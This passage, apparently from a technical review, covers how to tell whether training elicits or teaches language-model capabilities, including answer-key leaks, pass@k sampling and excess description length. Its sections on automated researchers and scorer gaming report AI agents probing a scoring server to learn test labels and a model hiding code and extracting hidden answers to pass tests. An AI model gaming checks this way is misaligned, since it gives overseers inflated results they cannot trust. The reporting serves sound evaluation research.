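1. Divide the data by question and not by row. GSM8K, for instance, has several proposed solutions to each problem. If one is in the training set and another in the test set, the ceiling model can learn the problem's answer from the first and recognise it in the second.
2. Give the method a file that contains only inputs, and check whether the remaining fields, such as identifiers or the order of the rows, reveal anything about the labels.
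3. Have another person, or a separate computer, keep the final test labels and do the scoring.
4. Write down the prompt, settings, stopping rule, number of runs, baselines and ceiling, and what will count as a valid answer.
5. Open the final labels and score the method once.
6. Publish a record of every look at a score, including development scores and abandoned runs.
7. If the final result prompts a change to the method, treat those labels as development labels from then on and find a new test set.

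The record matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 20 versions of a method guess at random on 256 two-way questions, each will be right about half the time, but the best will typically score about 56%. Readers who know about the other 19 can discount that figure.

### Routes that bypass training

| Part of the experiment | How the answers can get in | Safer practice |
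|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Researchers keep the wording with the highest accuracy | Choose the wording on other tasks |
| Hyperparameters, meaning the method's settings | Researchers tune them by accuracy | Use defaults, or a signal that needs no labels |
| Stopping time | Researchers stop when accuracy peaks | Fix a stopping rule beforehand |
| Class balance | The method assumes that half the labels are "True" because the dataset's makers arranged it so | Test on unequal proportions as well |
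| Consistency rule | The rule depends on which answers are correct | Derive the rule from the inputs alone |
| Pretraining | The model has already read the test questions with their answers | Write new questions |

The ICM researchers, for example, set α by watching how many labels the search rejected, a signal that doesn't require the held-back answers.

Class balance is easy to overlook because it seems too general to count as an answer. In Shrivastava and colleagues' bootstrapping experiments, every few-shot prompt contained equal numbers of examples the model had labelled "True" and "False". One version kept the 64 most confident labels of each kind from a set of 512. This works when true and false claims are about equally common. If only 5% of the 512 claims (about 26) were false, at least 38 of the 64 "False" examples would be wrong.

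The GSM8K test set reveals more, since it has exactly two solutions per problem, one right and one wrong. A method that compares the two can pick the better one without deciding whether either is correct. If a model's scores for right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width, and it classifies 70% of single solutions correctly, it would choose the right solution in about 77% of pairs. Shrivastava and colleagues did not enforce consistency on test answers, because a real user might have only one answer to judge.

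Pretraining is the hardest route to close, since the developers of a model rarely publish its training text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives four reasons to worry less about it:

- The Llama models scored close to chance zero-shot. But a poor prompt can also produce such scores, and a memorised answer that the model doesn't use by default is still memorised.
- The researchers had turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, so the exact test items were new. A model that remembered the answer to a problem could still use it to mark a solution.
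- Llama models, unlike Qwen models, do not improve on benchmarks when trained with random rewards. This is better evidence, although it is indirect.
- The data used to train the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant was not in that model's pretraining text. This settles the matter for the assistant's training data but not for the public benchmarks.

### A consistency rule made from the answers

According to the ICM paper, the consistency rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers to a question can't both be true. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the code used a much stronger rule, which can't be applied without knowing the golden labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if not.

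One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all wrong. The table uses invented probabilities to compare the two rules.

| Answer | Model's probability of "True" | Label under the stated rule | Label under the rule made from golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.05 | False | False |
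| Rome | 0.10 | False | False |
| Moscow | 0.30 | False | False |
| Saint Petersburg | 0.60 | True | False |

The stated rule allows one of the four answers to be true, so the mistake about Saint Petersburg remains. The stronger rule requires the four answers to be all true or all false. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.0009 for all "True" and 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.24 for all "False". A program that picks the more probable set will now label Saint Petersburg correctly, even though the model gives that answer a 0.60 probability of being true. The low probabilities for London and Rome are enough to produce this result.

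ICM could benefit in a second way, because its prompts contain the other labelled examples and four incompatible claims all marked "True" look implausible together. Mutual predictability may therefore favour the all-"False" set even if the model isn't sure about any of the cities.

The leak doesn't help every method. Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods that kept the rule for comparison. These methods find the single most plausible answer and mark its whole group as "True". In this example, they would get all four cities wrong unless a correct answer scored above 0.60.

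The leak's effect on ICM's score is uncertain. TruthfulQA results got only moderately worse when the ICM researchers removed the rule, so the leak probably explains a small part of the gain over zero-shot prompting. But a leak that added even a few points would be enough to undermine the published claim that ICM matched golden labels. The GSM8K result is safer, because a program can check whether two solutions end in the same number without knowing which number is right.

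The ICM researchers write that their results at first seemed "clearly too good to be true", and they checked in three ways whether they had accidentally used the labels. They re-ran the experiment several times on different datasets. They also ran the method on a copy of the data in a new file without the labels. Finally, one of them independently replicated the findings with different code and another model, the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

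These checks are good at catching a program that reads the wrong column or a bug in one person's code, but they could miss the TruthfulQA leak. Each example in these datasets has an identifier that shows which combinations of labels are possible, and on TruthfulQA the identifiers reflect the golden labels. The leak would remain if someone deleted the labels but kept the identifiers, and new code that used the same identifiers would reproduce it.

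A sharper check would be to replace the golden labels with random ones before generating any other field, then run the method as usual. Agreement with the random labels should average about 50% with or without this particular leak. But with the leak, the method would get a question's labels either all right or all wrong, which would rarely happen by chance on questions with many answers.

### A run that peaks and then collapses

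When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on 256 examples from Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled the whole batch. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

Guessing would get about 50%, so the same run can score 25 points above guessing or slightly below it, depending on when it stops. Someone with golden labels could stop at the peak, but a user without them would see the number of labels growing, the value of U, and perhaps some contradictions, with no warning that accuracy had started to fall. The period of high accuracy was short, so the user would also have been unlikely to stop at the right time by luck.

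The researchers may be able to find a warning sign that needs no labels, such as a sudden change in the share of examples marked "True". They would have to choose the sign using some runs and then test it on others. If they chose it after looking at the accuracy curve, the held-back answers would still leak into the method, through the stopping rule rather than the stopping time.

A fair report gives the accuracy at a stopping point fixed in advance, along with the whole curve. The peak is still interesting because the model did produce those labels, but it doesn't measure the accuracy a user of the method would get. ICM may not always fail on Alpaca, since the original paper reports 68.0% test accuracy there after fine-tuning on ICM's labels. Nobody has explained why that result differs from the collapse.

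Other unsupervised methods have the same weakness. The simple methods that collapsed on larger training sets did so within one or two passes through the data, because the changing model kept relabeling its own training data. Shrivastava and colleagues could avoid this by generating one fixed set of labels at the start, which removes the decision about when to stop. But when they used zero-shot labels made consistent, the results on small training sets were significantly worse.

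### Automated researchers and a visible score

Hiding the labels is also not enough if the method's designers can see the score as often as they like. In the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, the designers were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in separate, isolated environments and shared findings on a forum. Their task was to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels, as in the original weak-to-strong experiments. The weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Both had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

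To recover 0.97 of the gap, compared with the human researchers' 0.23, the agents needed 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues removed the training and test labels from the agents' environments. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the gap recovered. Agents could submit any number of times, so they could use the test scores to choose what to try next. The researchers acknowledge that this made their test set, in effect, a validation set, one that supplies labels for development.

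The agents also gamed the score. One trick was to train a model many times with different random seeds, keep the one with the highest score, and use it to train the next generation. Another was to extract individual labels from the server by changing the prediction on only one test question and seeing whether the score went up or down.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the weak model gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. The gap is then 200 questions, so correcting one answer raises the gap recovered by 0.005. The agents used this change in score to check their answers to the five questions they were least sure about. In this example, that could add at most 0.025, so it can't account for much of a score of 0.97. But with about 1,000 submissions, the agents could have learned every label.

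On the mathematics and coding tasks, the agents found ways to avoid using either the weak model's labels or the strong model's latent capability. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so they could choose it and ignore the weak model. They judged code by writing and running tests. They also grouped the coding solutions by the language model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct solutions. Wen and colleagues had balanced the coding labels at each level of difficulty to prevent a different shortcut, but had not foreseen any of these methods.

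Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same tricks appeared. Anthropic says the tricks do not invalidate the results because the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. That is reasonable, but nobody had predicted the tricks, so others may have gone unnoticed. The main search used the chat task because it was the hardest to game.

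Testing the methods on new tasks gives better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers took two methods the agents had developed on chat and applied them to mathematics and coding, allowing themselves to tune settings but not to add or remove parts.

| Method | Chat, where the agents developed it | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | not given here | 0.75 | made matters worse |

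The best method scored 0.47 on coding, still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second method depended heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code. Someone choosing a method for a task without labels could not have reliably predicted either result from the chat scores.

Wen and colleagues also tried to guard against shortcuts by including test questions that differed from the training questions, such as harder coding problems. But on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on these questions too, probably because the researchers had built both sets in much the same way. They therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

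The method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 had recovered 0.78 of the gap on chat, but on Sonnet it produced no gain beyond the noise. The method estimates when the weak model's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences. On Anthropic's production data, Sonnet's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they tried only a one-token choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first. If so, the trial failed because of one prompt format and is not strong evidence against the method.

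Wen and colleagues also suggest giving automated researchers several datasets to work on at once, so that a trick that works on only one of them helps less. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents optimise several safety benchmarks together. Those agents were trying to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, so their success is not evidence about weak-to-strong generalization.

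### When the model games the scorer

Even if the designers never see the final labels, the model may find a way to pass the test without doing the task. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

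METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, and METR's estimate depended on how it treated those attempts.

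| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard practice | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives no credit for tasks the model could also have done honestly, so the first figure may be too low. Counting it as success rewards the model for defeating the test. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

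The choice of how to score cheating matters even more when comparing a model before and after elicitation, because elicitation can change how often the model cheats. METR believes that the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the tasks both affect cheating. For example, a model might solve 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheat on 5. After researchers change the prompt, it might still solve 50 honestly but cheat on 25. Its score would stay at 50% if cheating counts as failure, but rise from 55% to 75% if cheating counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts would also produce an apparent gain, from 53% to 67%, because the excluded tasks are mostly ones the model used to fail.

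Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat, which complicates comparisons between them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A researcher at the center told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. If one version of a model receives such an instruction in an elicitation experiment, the other should receive it too.

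Experimenters should define cheating before the final run and have someone review the model's work without knowing whether it came from the original or the elicited version. They should publish the score with cheating counted as success, counted as failure, and excluded from the data. If the gain disappears when cheating counts as failure, the method may have elicited only more cheating.

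## Testing by repeated sampling whether a gain was elicited or taught

A gain measured against a fair baseline, with a sealed answer key and no sign of cheating, can still come from teaching rather than elicitation. Li and Liu distinguish the two by whether the original model could already reach the new behaviour within a practical budget. The most direct test is to ask the original model the same question many times and see whether it ever answers correctly.

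### What counts as within reach

The criterion needs a sampling budget because a nonzero probability of success means very little. A program that picks tokens at random could produce any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has one chance in 10²⁵⁰ of writing a particular 50-token proof, and nobody would say it has a latent ability to prove theorems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same observation and instead examines what fraction of problems a model can solve with a large but finite amount of compute.

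Reach depends on the combined probability of all the ways of writing a correct solution, so the probability of a single text is also the wrong thing to measure. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.83, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁸¹, even though each token is likely.

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | What the original model does | What training has to do |
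|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Often behaves as wanted, for instance by following a format | Make the behaviour dependable |
| Tail reweighting | Rarely succeeds, but does so within many attempts | Pick out the rare successes and make them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never succeeds, because success takes a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Change how attempts arise, for instance through search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
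| Unsupported | Never succeeds | Bring in new information or a different way of learning |

Demonstration-covered elicitation and tail reweighting stay within what the model can already do. Li and Liu define the unsupported regime as having a probability of exactly zero. Language models never assign a probability of zero, so in practice there is no sharp line between the unsupported regime and barrier-crossing.

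### How far reward training can move an answer

If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps reinforcement learning close to the original model, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(5), or about 148. If the original model was right 1% of the time, the relative weights become 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 for correct answers and 0.99 for wrong ones, so the trained model is right about 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99) = 60% of the time. If the original model was right once in a million attempts, the same training raises its accuracy to only about 0.015%.

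A smaller β allows larger changes. In the one-in-a-million case, the trained model would be right half the time if β were about 0.07. Many training runs use a far weaker penalty than that, or none at all, so the penalty alone can't explain why rare answers stay rare.

The formula also describes an ideal end point that accounts for every possible answer, whereas real training learns only from the attempts it samples and can't reward a correct answer that never appears. With eight attempts at a problem, a common number, a model that is right 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If the model is right once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.0008%.

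### Measuring reach with pass@k

The usual measure of reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the attempts at a problem are independent and each is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Correct per attempt, before training | pass@100, before training | Correct per attempt, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 63% | about 60% |
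| One in a million | about 0.01% | about 0.015% |

A hundred attempts would therefore probably reveal the answer that training is about to make common, and would almost certainly miss the other one.

Researchers score a model on a dataset by averaging pass@k over the problems. With a larger k, this average can distinguish models that score the same on a single attempt. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt and a model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest both score 10% at k = 1. At k = 100, the first scores almost 100%, while the second still scores 10%.

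In practice, nobody knows p. Researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@100 is 75%. The simpler formula, applied to the observed rate of 1%, gives 63% and underestimates pass@k on average.

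### Base models that overtook their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds to a model. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested models for coding and visual problems. They sampled up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem and gave the base and trained versions the same zero-shot prompt.

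The trained models scored higher with a single attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, grew, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, two other trained models started nearly 30 points ahead but ended up behind.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over one training run with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. The figures are percentages on MATH500 and on 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems.

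| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy on one attempt rose throughout, while the share of Omni-MATH problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by about 5 points. The results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH500, the trained model was slightly ahead of the original after 150 steps. Models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared also matched or slightly beat the original model's pass@256 on the held-out Omni-MATH problems.

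Lists of solved problems are more informative than averages because they show whether the trained model solved any problems that the original did not. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had not solved.

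The test can also detect teaching. Yue and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it scored clearly above its base model at every k. The flat result for reinforcement learning is therefore not just an artifact of the measure.

### Evidence that training can extend reach

Average pass@k can fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that it had originally failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only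 from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their explanation is that most of the training goes to problems that no longer need it. A model that is right in one of eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1, so more practice on that problem can barely raise the score and instead narrows the model's answers to a few favoured solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, so that training could only discourage wrong answers, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

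Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the most controlled evidence in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. The task was to reduce a string to a target letter within 256 tokens. Easy problems fitted within the limit when solved one rule at a time, but harder ones did not, so the model had to find valid shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step.

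The test had 16 problems at each of five levels of difficulty. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 problems at the five levels, from easiest to hardest. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, the model solved problems even at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The original model had failed in all of its nearly 33,000 attempts at those levels, so its average success rate there was probably below one in 10,000.

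The shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps at about 12,500, so a shorter run would have suggested that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own successful attempts, which Li and Liu consider a fairer comparison than ordinary fine-tuning. That copy improved faster at first, then stalled and picked up many invalid shortcuts.

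Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment on simplifying logical circuits with an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen3-4B. The starting model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the token limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, in 16 attempts each. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, and used it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

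Other experiments changed the training so that there was something to reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started with a model that never wrote a program that passed every test, so an all-or-nothing reward gave it nothing to learn from. The researchers first rewarded programs for each test they passed. Fewer than 1% of the model's programs then passed every test, but that was enough for it to learn when the researchers switched to the all-or-nothing reward, and it ended up solving nearly all of the tasks. Rewarding partial success first resembles what Li and Liu recommend for crossing a barrier.

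Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving smaller steps that the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 35% of the time. Under Li and Liu's criterion, training has taught the model to solve the problem, because the complete solution was out of reach before, even though training only elicited the steps. An experimenter should therefore say whether a claim is about the steps or the whole problem.

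### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Much of the newer evidence on ordinary mathematics training still favours elicitation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also finds that longer training modestly improves reasoning. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared several trained models with their originals and found that questions only the originals solved outnumbered those only the trained models solved.

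Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models from which their training started. These starting models had already learned to reason at length, a case that Yue and colleagues had hardly covered. Yang divides each gain into three parts:

- Finishing is answering before the token limit.
- Reliability is being right more often once finished.
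- Reach is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in the other direction.

Subtracting the reverse count matters because a model can easily fail all eight attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If it is right 5% of the time, this will happen about two times in three. Across four sets of physics and mathematics problems, reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 5 remained in that group after more sampling and a reading of the solutions. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and its definition of reach is strict, since it excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once.

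The clearest recent case on the other side is *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-parameter model writes formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The trained model also solved more problems within 8 attempts than the starting model did within 256.

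Both sets of results may hold, but under different conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds gains in pass@128 only when pretraining covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Competition mathematics fails the first condition because it is common in pretraining texts, while invented rule systems can meet both. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that reach can grow or shrink depending on the training data, the benchmark and the original model.

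The result of repeated sampling can also depend on when in training it is done. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that, in a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on one attempt kept climbing. The paper describes the early phase both as expanding the model's reasoning boundary and as unlocking latent capabilities, an example of how loosely researchers still use these terms.

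A gain from a short training run on familiar mathematics is probably elicited, like the gains from meaningless rewards. If the task is unusual or the run is long, the experimenter has to check whether the gain was elicited or taught.

### Guesses, budgets and answer keys

Repeated sampling gives a model many chances to guess. On the true-or-false tasks used to test ICM, pass@k is useless, since ten random guesses include a right answer 99.9% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

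Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the original model had reached the correct answer to 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. On AIME24, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the same was true of 5 out of 6. Both samples are small. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, and proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. The paper uses another language model to judge the reasoning, so its results depend on how reliable that judge is. Programming problems with many tests suit this kind of experiment better because a correct program is much harder to guess.

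Whether a gain looks elicited or taught also depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to search for information did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen, and takes this as evidence of new ability. But sixteen attempts may be too few, since the starting models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the trained ones.

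The number of tokens per attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. Yang selected problems on which the trained models did better under a limit of 4,000 tokens. On those problems, the trained models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models reached 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. The string-rewriting result also depends on the token limit, because the harder problems were hard only under a limit of 256 tokens. With more tokens, the original model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. Experimenters should fix the number of attempts and the token limit before they see any results, use the best prompt they have for the original model, and draw fresh samples for every problem that only one version solved.

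Finally, computing pass@k means checking every attempt, so researchers can use it on test tasks but not on the tasks that motivate unsupervised elicitation.

Even on a task nobody can mark, researchers can also measure how probable the trained model's outputs are according to the original model. Yue and colleagues found that, on two AIME24 problems, the original model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the likelier of its own. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, reports that the original model assigned low probability to the solutions its method produced. A high probability suggests that the original model could already produce such outputs, but it doesn't show that they are better than its usual ones.

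## Testing by the amount of training information whether a gain was elicited or taught

Repeated sampling can't separate elicitation from teaching on true-or-false tasks, because ten guesses almost always include a right answer. An experimenter can instead measure how much the model had to learn from its training labels. A few examples should be enough to show the model what to do if it already has the capability, but teaching it a missing capability should take far more information.

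Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called excess description length. It applies to training on labelled examples, and an experimenter can compute it from an ordinary training log and a held-out test set.

### Coding labels with a model that learns

The measure treats a model as a way to compress labels. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, a code based on its predictions needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that label. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with 0.97 takes about 0.04 bits, and one with 0.03 takes about 5 bits. This number of bits is also the model's loss on the label, which fine-tuning reduces.

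Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model, the same training procedure and the same questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers:

1. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it.
2. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical.
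4. They move on to the next answer, which will usually cost fewer bits if the model has improved.

The total cost is the sum of the losses on each label just before training on it. Part of this cost would remain even with the final model, which still can't predict every label perfectly. Subtracting that part leaves the information that the model absorbed and can use on new examples:

excess description length = Σᵢ (loss on label i before training on it) − n × (final test loss)

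Here n is the number of training labels, and the test loss is the average loss on held-out labels. Training may go through the data several times, but the sum covers only the first pass, because Bob has all the labels after that. The result can be negative if training makes the model worse on new examples, for instance because it has memorised the training examples.

### Two runs with the same final loss

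Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Both start at chance, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and finish at 0.2 bits. One model's loss drops after 10 labels, while the other's falls linearly over the whole run.

| | Drop after 10 labels | Steady fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the labels during training, bits | 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.2 = 208 | 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 |
| Cost with the final model, bits | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 |
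| Excess description length, bits | 8 | about 400 |

The two models can have the same accuracy before and after training, so you couldn't tell them apart by their scores. But 8 bits are only enough to pick one option out of 256, so the first model's training probably just selected which of its existing abilities to use for the task.

"4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", but even one worked example can show the model which kind the experimenter wants. Suppose a model starts with eight equally likely interpretations of a task, each predicting a different answer to the first question. The correct answer then provides 3 bits of information and rules out the other seven interpretations.

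Donoway and colleagues also expect the excess to change differently as the training set grows. In one of their simplified models of teaching, a task consists of separate concepts, and the learner can handle each one only after seeing an example of it. The next table applies their formula to 100 equally common concepts, where learning a concept saves 1 bit on every question about it, and compares the result with a model whose loss always drops after 10 labels, as in the first run above.

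| Training labels | Elicited: total bits | Elicited: bits per label | Taught: total bits | Taught: bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 179 | 8 | 0.04 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.008 | 100 | 0.10 |

The average falls with each additional label in the elicited case but first rises in the taught case, because after 20 labels the taught model has hardly improved. For the same reason, its total at that point is smaller than in the elicited case. A small excess is therefore evidence of elicitation only if the model has also improved a lot.

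### Format, random labels and rare inputs

Learning the format of an answer can distort the measure. Suppose a model has to write "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no" but initially gives this wording a low probability. If the loss on the fixed words starts at 12 bits and falls steadily to zero over 20 examples, they add about 120 bits to the excess. These bits are unrelated to the capability, yet they amount to 15 times the 8 bits in the elicited run.

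Format learning can also make teaching look like elicitation. The excess per example may fall while the model learns the format and rise only when it starts to learn the task. An experimenter who stops early would see only the fall. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, or showing the model the format beforehand, for example with a few-shot prompt.

Random labels should give an excess of about zero, however long the training lasts. A model that starts at 1 bit per yes-or-no label can't improve on new labels, because the training labels contain no information about them. If it memorises the training set and its test loss rises to 1.3 bits, 1,000 labels give an excess of about −300 bits. Shuffling the labels is therefore a useful check, and Donoway and colleagues report that it brought their measurements close to zero. A clearly positive result would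 suggest a fault in the experiment or that the model had learned the reply format, which random labels can still teach.

Rare inputs are a more serious problem for safety testers. If learning a rule lowers the loss by 1 bit on 1% of questions, it lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. Over 1,000 labels, this adds at most 10 bits to the measure on average, even if the model has learned an entirely new and dangerous skill. A tester worried about a rare kind of question should compute the measure on those questions alone.

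### Giving one model the skill beforehand

The measure is hard to validate because researchers usually don't know whether a capability was latent to begin with. Donoway and colleagues got around this by creating both cases. They taught a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with the usual operator symbols, and then trained it on a related target task. The excess per example fell, as expected in elicitation, whereas without the earlier training it rose at first, as expected in teaching.

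This is better evidence than a comparison of tasks that merely seem easy or hard for a model, because prior skill is the main difference. The experiments covered Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5 models and TinyStories-1B, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance.

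### Training very few parameters

Researchers can also limit the training information by limiting how many parameters may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap to full fine-tuning, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across different tasks, model families and model sizes. At 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, which leaves little room for a complicated new skill.

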